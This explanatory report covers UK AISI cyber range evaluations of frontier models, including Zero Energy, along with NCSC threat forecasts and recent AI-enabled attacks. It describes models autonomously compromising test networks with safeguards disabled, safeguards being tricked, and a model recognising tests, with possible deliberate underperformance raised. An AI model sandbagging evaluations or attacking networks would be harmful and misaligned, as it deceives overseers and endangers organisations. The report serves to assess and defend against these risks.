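GPT-5.5 was the second model to reach this level. Digital Watch reports that it completed 2 runs in 10, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 3. AISI's figure is better to use because it is later and first-hand, although a difference of one run hardly affects the conclusion. The two companies' models reached this level within weeks of each other, so the advance did not depend on anything unique to Anthropic's model.

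AISI then received a later saved version, or checkpoint, of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. The rise from three to six could be partly luck, because the plausible ranges for the two success rates overlap. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before, so a real improvement is more likely. AISI concluded that a model's capabilities can change notably between releases. A test of an early version may be out of date by the time customers receive the model.

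By August, four publicly released closed models had solved The Last Ones, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The best two solved it in 6 and 7 of 10 runs. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

The two bodies assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI due for open-weight release. It averaged 17 steps and completed the attack once in ten runs. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, had averaged 11. Kimi K3's average is close to that of Opus 4.6, which never completed the attack, so a rare success may not be apparent from the average. For an attacker who can try repeatedly, that one successful run may matter more than the average.

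The Last Ones was also becoming less useful for comparing the leading models, because a range leaves little room to measure improvement once models complete most of it. AISI planned harder ranges with active defences, and by December 2026 it was reporting results from a harder test, Zero Energy.

### The time horizon

Pass rates on different tests are hard to compare over several years, so AISI also expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes with a given probability, usually 80%. Task length is the time a human expert would take.

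To calculate it, AISI first assigns each narrow task the time a human would need to complete it. Specialists have been timed on just over a third of the tasks, and experts estimated the times for the rest. Researchers then record how often a model succeeds on tasks of different lengths and fit a curve to the results. The figures below are invented to illustrate the method.

| Time a human expert needs | Model's success rate |
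|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 16 minutes | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 20% |

This model has an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes and a 50% horizon of 64 minutes. These horizons measure how long the tasks would take a person, and the model may need more or less time. It can also solve some much longer tasks, but less reliably. AISI estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and says the estimate applies only to tasks similar to those in its suite.

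The estimate assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. AISI knows these conditions understate what models can do. It keeps the token limit because it wants to test old and new models under the same conditions, and because the newest models succeed so often without the limit that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them.

Researchers can estimate how quickly horizons double by plotting those of successive leading models. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length before answering appeared. A 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes in a year if it doubled every eight months, and to about 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. AISI regards the change as an acceleration but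 warns that the fitted curve is not a forecast.

The estimate is based on a small number of models. AISI recalculated it with each model left out in turn to check whether any one of them had skewed it, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend had implied. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a single jump.

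Part of the difficulty is that the suite has too few long tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the 2.5 million token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth when AISI removed the limit. The suite can therefore show that such a model's time horizon is long, but not how long a task must be before the model begins to fail.

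Other groups' results show similar rates. AISI calculates from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons in software engineering, that these have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and found that offensive cyber capability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019 (The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). These findings make it less likely that the speed AISI found is due to its choice of tasks. They do not rule out a flaw in the method, because Lyptus followed METR's approach.

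The token limit affects both the time horizon measured for models and how fast that horizon appears to grow. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the time horizon of frontier models rose from about two hours to about 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. Any estimate of how fast cyber capability doubles is therefore incomplete unless it states the token limit.

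The 14 hours in that result is the length of narrow task that a leading model completes 80% of the time with 50 million tokens, whereas the 20 hours for The Last Ones is AISI's estimate of how long a person would need to complete that range. AISI did not use the ranges to calculate time horizons because it had only two at the time.

### What a score leaves out

All these tests measure a model working alone. Many attackers would use one as an assistant, and the relevant measure is then "uplift", which is how much better a person does with the model than without it. A model that fails a cyber range test by itself might still explain a difficult step to someone who can manage the others, but a capable model might be little use to a novice who does not know what to ask.

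AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to test how much AI models help people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants attempted three complete attack chains. On the easiest, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical skills. The estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI.

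Novices gained most on the opening questions. The researchers think AI gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it helped them carry out every stage. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more further messages to get an answer. In this respect, the trial was closer to ordinary use than AISI's capability tests are.

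Its results were soon out of date, however, because the participants had used the models as chatbots. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people without cyber expertise can now solve the hard tasks from RAND's human studies by using agents, which carry out the work themselves. Participants using chatbots from August 2025 had found those tasks very difficult, even with eight hours to work on them. A model's score when working alone may therefore be a better guide to what a novice can achieve than it was in 2025, because the novice has less to do.

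Better tooling could raise the scores further. AISI's simple scaffold makes models easier to compare, but a determined attacker would adapt a scaffold to the model and the target. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models it tested in 2026, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

Ranges with planted weaknesses have another limitation, since their designers know that a way through exists. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws or prepared routes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the suite's 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found several zero-days in the process, including one in a widely used database system. Neither model solved any of the challenges in the hardest category.

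The same assessment also tested evasion, which AISI's first two ranges did not reward because they had no penalty for setting off an alarm. Astra succeeded in the evasion tests 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra was well ahead on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A model can evidently get much better at attacking systems without getting better at staying hidden.

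## The Zero Energy test of December 2026

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a new cyber range, Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted route to the target, and its security is much stronger. Two OpenAI models still solved it in every run they finished. The result is strong evidence that a model could break into a well-protected network by itself, but it is not proof, because the test conditions helped the models in several ways.

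### Design and goal

The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that SpecterOps helped to build it and the NCSC helped to review its security architecture. Some press accounts give the NCSC a larger role. CursDeGuvernare's Romanian report, *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, describes it as a design partner. AISI says it built its harder ranges "in consultation with the NCSC", which is closer to a review.

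The network has separate corporate, management and research domains. A domain is a group of computers with shared accounts and administrators, so an intruder who controls one does not automatically control another. The network's protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection software that detects and blocks malicious activity on individual machines. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* calls the network "weakly defended", but AISI used that phrase for The Last Ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* shows.

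The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain and prove it by returning a stored credential belonging to the domain's main administrator account. AISI gave them this goal and no hints. They started on a machine with a network connection but no login details. AISI intended them to break into the company's outward-facing computers first, but a configuration mistake let them reach internal systems from the start.

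AISI ran the tests with internet access and the models' cyber safeguards turned off. It monitored the models separately to keep them within the limits of the test, according to CursDeGuvernare.

### Results

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the model's public release, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

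| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Most headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took about three times as long and used 73.1 million tokens. The newer model needed less than half as much time and money as its predecessor.

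The success rates are much more certain than those from the earlier ranges, where a typical result was three successes in ten. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate starts at about 74%. For GPT-6 Astra it starts at about 72%, or 62% if the interrupted run counts as a failure. AISI completed 23 runs with the Astra models, all on the same range, so the results are good evidence of reliability on Zero Energy but very weak evidence of how success would vary from one company's network to another.

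GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same unintended access as the other two models and still failed, so internal access alone evidently did not make the range easy. However, the jump from no successes to complete success probably exaggerates the difference between the models, because each run had a single goal and a moderate improvement can be enough to turn regular failure into regular success. Irregular found a large but less dramatic gain on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attack workflows, where the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

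AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this in its earlier ranges. The behaviour could reflect the new test as well as the new models, since a range with a planted route gives a model less need to do original research.

The speed surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market when AISI first used Zero Energy. CursDeGuvernare reports that AISI had raised its forecasts throughout the year and that progress had still outpaced them. The Prime Minister received the findings before he spoke publicly about AI on 30 November, according to Mynet's Turkish news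 report *GPT-6.2 Astra'dan 'ürküten' başarı*.

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability, the company's highest level. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. The models' performance in Zero Energy fits most of this definition. It fits "end-to-end" least well, because the models skipped the break-in from outside. OpenAI also based its rating on other evidence, so the rating does not depend on this test.

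### From the range to real organisations

Someone who argues that these models can compromise real organisations because they solved Zero Energy is relying on five premises:

1. An attacker can get a model to work as it did for AISI.
2. The attacker can get the model into a similar starting position.
3. The target's network is no harder to get through than Zero Energy.
4. Nobody notices the attack and stops it in time.
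5. Reaching the test's goal amounts to a serious compromise.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns in its abstract that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. OpenAI had put several layers of safeguards on GPT-6 Astra. It responded to the Zero Energy results by pointing out that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. It said it had tightened the safeguards on the released version and that customers had to pass extra checks for fuller cyber access.

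These safeguards are not fully reliable. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the company adjusted what the model would refuse after finding that it had become easier to trick. AISI's specialists had also defeated GPT-5.5's protections earlier in the year. But keeping a monitored model working on an attack for 15 hours is harder than extracting a prohibited answer, because OpenAI's systems would have many more chances to detect the attack. The premise is therefore doubtful for a criminal using the public service. It is much more plausible for someone who has stolen the model, or who uses an open-weight model of equal ability, which the NCSC expects to exist during 2027.

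**Getting into position.** AISI acknowledged that the configuration mistake put the models in "a position of assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already got inside. The test is therefore not evidence that they can break in from the internet. That limit is less important because attackers have other ways in. A person could deceive an employee to get access and leave the rest to the model. The test still does not show that a model could carry out a whole attack given only a company's name.

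AISI plans to isolate the network more strongly in the next version and to test the models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. If the models succeed from inside but often fail from outside, the initial break-in will be the main obstacle. If they succeed from both, this objection will largely no longer apply.

**Comparing the networks.** Zero Energy was less secure than its designers wanted in two respects. AISI had switched off a group of Windows protections, including one that isolates login credentials from the rest of the system, because they did not work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. This matters because the goal of the test was to obtain a credential, although the protection might not have covered that one. The software also lacked any security updates issued since the start of September, so it was at least ten weeks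 out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. If a successful attack relied on a flaw that a later update had fixed, a fully updated network would have blocked it.

Neither weakness makes the range unrealistic, because many organisations are slow to install updates. The NCSC urges them to fix vulnerabilities within hours, which suggests that most don't already do so. But both weaknesses make it harder to say that the models would succeed against a company that does everything right.

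The other differences could make a real company easier or harder to compromise than Zero Energy, depending on the company. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on the company's own premises. It has no cloud identity services, no real users and no old systems. AISI noted that a network without any cloud services is unusual today. A larger network would take longer to explore, and cloud services might have defences that the range lacked, but users can be deceived and old systems are often the easiest to attack.

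Irregular's tests on real software and hardware also suggest that a model's success depends heavily on the target. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category. So a model can solve one well-protected range every time and still fail against the hardest real targets.

**Avoiding detection.** Zero Energy's endpoint protection ran automatically and did not prevent the models from succeeding. But nobody was watching the network, and no person or other AI system responded to alerts. A competent security team might have cut off the models' access partway through. It would have had a reasonable chance of stopping GPT-6.2 Astra, which took a median of 15.4 hours, and a better chance of stopping GPT-6 Astra, which took 42.6. A company whose staff watch the network only during office hours would have less time to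 respond, because a 15.4-hour attack that began at six in the evening would be over by half past nine the next morning.

Solving the range is also weak evidence that a model can avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it but had done about as well as GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's evasion tests. An attacker could also try to finish before anyone reacts, which becomes easier as models get faster.

**Doing real damage.** The models only had to obtain a credential. They did not have to copy research, shut down services or keep their access after an administrator noticed them. But an intruder who controlled the main administrator account would be well placed to do most of these things in the research domain. This is probably the safest of the five premises, as long as "compromise" means control of important systems and not a completed theft or an outage.

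The premises must all be true of the same attack. This is most likely when the attacker has an unrestricted model and some way into the network, and the target has ordinary security and nobody monitoring its network. It is least likely when a criminal uses the public version of a model against a company with a good security team. AISI similarly wrote that an attacker would still need to get initial access, and to avoid or act faster than any security team monitoring the network. Mathur thinks these barriers may do little to stop an attack, but the test did not include them, so it provides no evidence on that point.

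Real attacks in the same period do not settle the question. The Jakarta Post mentions AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and the British work and pensions ministry, but does not say how much of the work AI did. The British government had not yet named the ministry's attacker.

### Why the result may understate the models' ability

AISI called its findings a conservative estimate. Better scaffolding, a larger token budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results, according to Help Net Security. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, who might take over when a model got stuck. The Astra models already succeeded every time on Zero Energy, so extra help could only have made them faster or cheaper there, but it could make more difference on harder networks.

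The models could design their own experiments, so AISI also thought they should be able to deal with unfamiliar systems and do more than the test had measured. This seems plausible, but nobody has tested it yet. AISI planned to try models from other companies too, but in early December it was not yet known whether only OpenAI's models behaved this way.

Another possible source of error is that the model may have recognised the test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, but a perfect score leaves little room for that. It might also attack a simulation more readily than a real network. That would affect what the model is willing to do unasked, but its reluctance to attack a real network would be less of an obstacle to an attacker who had removed its safeguards.

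All of these reasons concern what the models can do from where they started, so they do not cancel out the advantages the models had. The result is a minimum for what the models can do in an attack that begins inside a network with no security team. They might have done worse in the test AISI meant to run, because they might sometimes have failed to get in from outside.

### Peter Haigh's reading

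Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, published his assessment the same day in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He was certain that the result marked a shift in what frontier models could do. "The world of cyber has fundamentally changed compared to a year ago," he said, according to News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026).

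According to Infosecurity Magazine, he said the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise "any hardened organization" and were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

These positions are consistent because the second claim is much weaker than the first. Showing that a model can reliably compromise any hardened organisation would require testing it against many well-defended networks with people responding. It could compromise some organisations as long as some are easier targets than Zero Energy. Haigh thought the range might be more secure than many live networks, based on the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters. The NCSC's staff are well placed to make this comparison because they reviewed the range's design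 and deal with the aftermath of serious attacks on real companies.

Haigh gave no figure for the proportion of networks at risk, and readers cannot check the NCSC's experience of ordinary security practices. A company with weaker controls than Zero Energy may have a security team, which Zero Energy lacked. Haigh's claim is also about what the models could do, and an attacker would still have to get past the safeguards. "Perhaps likely" seems about right for a claim that rests on one simulated network and a good deal of unpublished experience.

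Haigh's practical advice does not depend on the exact proportion. He told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to reassess their resilience urgently. He acknowledged that his recommended measures were not new. Most also protect against human attackers, so an organisation that acted on his advice would benefit even if the models proved less effective on real networks than on Zero Energy.

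## How the National Cyber Security Centre assesses the threat from AI

AISI tests what a model can do, while analysts at the NCSC try to forecast which attackers will use an ability, against whom, and how soon. A model may be able to take over a simulated network long before any criminal group uses a model to take over a real one, and criminals can cause serious harm with models that do badly in AISI's tests.

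The NCSC released its first public forecast of the threat from AI, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, in January 2024. It sorted attackers into three groups: highly capable states; other capable states, together with organised criminals and companies that sell to states; and novices, such as opportunistic criminals and politically motivated hackers. It rated each group's intent, skill and resources, then judged how much AI would help the group at each stage of an attack over the next two years. It expected novices to gain most in phishing, where they started from a low base, and hardly any gain for any group in moving between computers inside a network.

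In November 2026 Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that China "highly likely has the intent and is best positioned" to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. AISI's tests of models can show that the necessary tools exist, but only intelligence work can show whether the Chinese state intends to use them in Britain.

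### Sources and the probability yardstick

The NCSC Assessment team writes these forecasts. It combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic research and open sources, and consults experts in government, companies and partner countries. Pat McFadden, then Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, launched the second assessment in May 2025, saying "today we are declassifying an intelligence assessment", according to Tech Monitor. So at least some of the public text was once classified, but readers cannot tell which judgements rest on intelligence.

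The analysts describe likelihood using terms from the probability yardstick, the standard scale of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for analysts across government. Annex B of the 2023 summit papers used the same probability ranges for the terms it defined.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
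| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

"Realistic possibility" is probably the easiest term to misread, because it means slightly less than an even chance. News reports and summaries also tend to use the terms loosely. In a June 2026 speech, Horne said it was "highly likely" that attackers would use AI against known flaws in old technology in critical infrastructure by 2028. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a summary by RUSI, which hosted the speech, uses "likely" instead. On the yardstick, that change lowers the probability from 80–90% to 55–75%.

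### The three assessments compared

The NCSC's second assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, dates from May 2025. Its third, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), covers the period to 2028. It came out alongside the agency's Annual Review on 3 November 2026, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. The last column of the table below gives judgements from the Annual Review and Horne's speeches.

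| Subject | January 2024 (two years ahead) | May 2025 (to 2027) | Autumn 2026 (to 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall effect | Almost certainly more attacks, with greater impact | Almost certainly more frequent and more intense threats | Highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency |
| New kinds of attack | The threat comes from better versions of existing techniques | Growth highly likely to come from existing techniques, not new ones | Main effect is to speed up existing techniques |
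| Flaws in software | Likely to make work on exploits more efficient, for attackers who are already capable | Almost certainly more exploitation of known flaws; highly likely to help skilled attackers with zero-days | Highly likely that attackers will use AI against known flaws in old infrastructure technology |
| Who gains | Sophisticated uses highly likely to stay with expert, well-resourced attackers at first; improved tools almost certain to reach criminals and states as a market develops | Tools highly likely to spread to more states and other groups | Russia and China highly likely to use AI more routinely |
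| Ransomware and crime | Likely to add to the global ransomware threat | Criminal use of AI highly likely to increase | Highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure |

The analysts' view of zero-days changed most between the first two assessments. In January 2024 they assumed there would be no major breakthrough in AI, and mentioned zero-days only as something a breakthrough might affect. Fifteen months later they thought it highly likely that AI would help skilled attackers find and exploit zero-days. They also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

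The analysts' forecast about the spread of tools changed less. In January 2024 they were almost certain that a market in AI-enabled tools would make better capability available to criminals and states. In May 2025 they judged it highly likely that such tools would let more states and other groups break into systems. "Highly likely" is one step below "almost certain" on the yardstick, but the two judgements are worded differently, so the analysts had not necessarily lost confidence.

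The second assessment also covered defenders in more detail. The analysts saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI tools for cyber defence by 2027, so they thought a "digital divide" would almost certainly separate organisations that kept up from a large number that did not. If defences did not improve, they saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers.

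By autumn 2026 the NCSC was forecasting more specific events, such as a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the Annual Review, still includes a general judgement about speed and scale. But it is easier to check whether such an attack has happened than whether the "volume" of attacks has risen, which requires a baseline. "AI-powered malware" is ambiguous, since it could mean malware that a model helped to write or malware that queries a model as it runs, and the first condition is much easier to meet. "By 2028" is also vague, though the NCSC spoke elsewhere of attacks "within two years", which suggests late 2028.

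The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, gave a warning with a shorter horizon in a rare joint statement on 22 June 2026. According to *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the agencies warned that advanced models were likely to increase cyber risk for businesses and governments "over the coming months". They also said that AI was already making intrusions more efficient, and that company leaders should not leave the problem to their technical staff. The five governments share intelligence, so their agreement is weaker support for the NCSC's judgement than five independent assessments would be.

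### What the NCSC saw in 2026

The Annual Review covers the year to 31 August 2026. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber-attacks, 337 of which needed its support, and it classed 80 of those as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). In large organisations, 88% of incidents began when an attacker exploited a public-facing application or a remote access service, sent a phishing message or misused a valid account.

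All four routes are older than generative AI. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) reports that none of the AI use the NCSC observed in real attacks had made a new class of attack possible. Even intruders linked to states often got in through flaws that already had a patch. Horne's explanation was that organisations had put up with weaknesses for years and that attackers could now find and exploit them on a much larger scale. His example, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reported, was a set of flaws in PHP, a programming language common on websites. The NCSC sent British organisations 110,000 notifications and alerts about them, a figure that does not measure how many organisations attackers broke into.

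Horne gave a separate count in June, saying that the NCSC had dealt with about 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and that roughly three-quarters had links to states such as Russia, China and Iran. He did not say how many involved AI. The Annual Review came with the observation that Russian hackers had been adapting and retraining open-source models instead of building their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. The analysts had expected most groups to do this in 2025, but had thought that highly capable states might build or tune their own systems. Even a well-resourced state seems to find public models good enough for some purposes.

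The sharpest change came after the review period ended. From September 2026 the NCSC saw a marked rise in attacks that used agentic offensive frameworks, which connect an AI model to ordinary hacking tools. The model plans a step, runs a tool, reads the result and chooses what to try next, and can repeat this many times without human input. Many of the frameworks began as legitimate software for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses.

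Organisations in several sectors reported automated attempts against their internet-facing systems. Some temporarily lost services and others were breached, according to an NCSC statement quoted in Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026). Neither the weaknesses nor the agents' tools were new. The NCSC thought the important changes were speed, persistence and low cost. Persistence probably matters most to an ordinary organisation, because a human criminal who fails at one company has a reason to move on, while someone running a framework loses very little by letting it keep trying.

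Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that Infrawatch, a security intelligence company, had tracked 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 networked computers. Some of the operators may be legitimate testers, so the figure is better evidence of how widely available the frameworks are than of how many attacks take place. In guidance published on 24 November, the NCSC advised organisations to take unnecessary services off the public internet, limit automated requests and plant decoys that would reveal an agent's presence and waste its time.

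### The role of open-weight models

Attackers often combined the frameworks with cheap open-weight models or with access to closed models that resellers had obtained illegally. Neither gave them the best cyber capability available, but they evidently did not need it against targets with default passwords or badly configured systems, so restricting the newest models would have done little to prevent most of these attacks.

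The lag between open-weight and closed models matters more for harder targets. In 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on narrow cyber tasks. Its cyber range results suggest a similar lag, since Kimi K3, assessed by August, roughly matched the average performance of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that solved Zero Energy, in September 2026. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model of similar cyber ability would appear between January and April 2027, leaving organisations only months to prepare. That timing fits the NCSC's expectation that one will exist during 2027. The projection assumes that leading open-weight developers keep publishing their weights, and that a lag measured mostly on short tasks also holds for long attacks.

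### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) lost some of its online services on the evening of Thursday 26 November 2026, partly because officials had taken services offline as a precaution. The losses included the portals for the state pension and universal credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. Regular payments continued. The department said it had no evidence that customers' data had been lost, but investigators were still looking into whether the attackers had read or removed any.

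On 30 November Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the government was confirming that the cyber attack on the DWP was "AI-enabled". According to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*, he based this on the "speed and nature of the activity" that staff had observed. Investigators had not published a forensic finding. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) noted that the government had not identified the tools, methods or attackers, and warned against treating its assessment as a completed investigation.

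Speed alone is weak evidence of AI use, because attackers have used fast automated scripts without AI for decades. An attack that changed course intelligently in response to each result would point more clearly to a model. Burnham may have meant this by the "nature" of the activity, but he gave no details. The NCSC and GC3 were both working with the department, so he may also have had unpublished technical advice. It is reasonable to think that the attackers probably used AI tools, particularly given the wider rise in such attacks. However, how much the AI contributed is unknown, and the published evidence was too weak to justify the word "confirming".

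Three days later, in LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*, Burnham made the broader claim that there had been more cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no figures and did not define an attack. The definition matters because one framework can make a huge number of attempts, so attempts could rise far more than successful intrusions.

Other serious incidents that autumn had no established link to AI. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* reported that in October hackers tampered with the refrigeration controls of French supermarkets, and some units rose above 50°C. More suspected attacks followed in several European countries in November. The NCSC used them to warn about badly protected connected equipment, which is vulnerable whether or not the attacker has AI.

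### How the earlier forecasts did

The forecast about the spread of tools has been the most accurate. In January 2024 the analysts were almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone who would pay. In May 2025 they thought it highly likely that skilled criminals would get around the safeguards on AI models and commercial penetration-testing tools, and sell the results as a service. The attacks of autumn 2026 match this closely, including the use of testing tools and illegal resellers. The main difference is that many attackers didn't need a skilled criminal to supply them, because they could use a legitimate framework and an open-weight model.

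The analysts also seem to have been right that AI would improve existing techniques before it created new ones. But the evidence comes from the NCSC itself and covers only the attacks it detected, and a new kind of attack would be harder to detect.

It is much less clear whether AI has raised the number and impact of attacks, even though the forecast used "almost certainly", the highest term on the yardstick. At the time of its previous Annual Review, the NCSC had counted 204 nationally significant incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* (2026). The 2026 figure of 80 is about 60% lower. These counts don't confirm the forecast, but they don't refute it either, because AI might have prevented an even larger fall and the most serious incidents are a small part of all attacks. The rise since September is better evidence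 for the forecast, but it came after the two years the first assessment covered.

The forecasts about automation were too cautious, at least about what models could do. The analysts had expected AI to give attackers little or no help in moving through a network before January 2026. Within about three months of that date, AISI reported that a model had completed its corporate range, which requires moving through a network. In the second assessment, the analysts judged the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" to 2027 and said that skilled attackers would still need to be involved.

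Zero Energy puts that judgement in doubt, and a probability of 25–35% now looks low. However, the models started inside the network, so they did not carry out a full end-to-end attack, and nobody has shown publicly that an attacker has done so against a well-protected organisation. In December, Peter Haigh took the view that the newest models might well be able to compromise some company networks on their own, which is a considerable change from the agency's position in May 2025.

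Other judgements are nearly impossible to grade. An event described as a "realistic possibility" is close to a coin toss, so neither outcome would show that the analysts were wrong. "Highly likely" events, forecast at 80–90%, should also fail to happen occasionally. A fair test would check dozens of judgements to see whether about 85% of the "highly likely" ones came true.

### The warning about encryption

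On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, issued an advisory to agencies that work with national security systems. The NSA said that frontier AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. It called these discoveries, together with the prospect of quantum computers, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported. The NSA urged the agencies to move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand both ordinary and future quantum computers.

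The NSA also issued a calmer statement the same day with the American Office of the National Cyber Director and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They had assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The three bodies did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), but they predicted that criminals and hostile states would eventually have similar AI capabilities.

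ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presented this as a disagreement. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the two statements answered different questions, which is the better reading. An adversary can record encrypted traffic today and keep it until decryption becomes possible. A government file that must stay secret for 20 years is therefore already at risk if somebody finds a practical way to read it ten years from now, even though nobody can read it today and most people's daily communications are safe.

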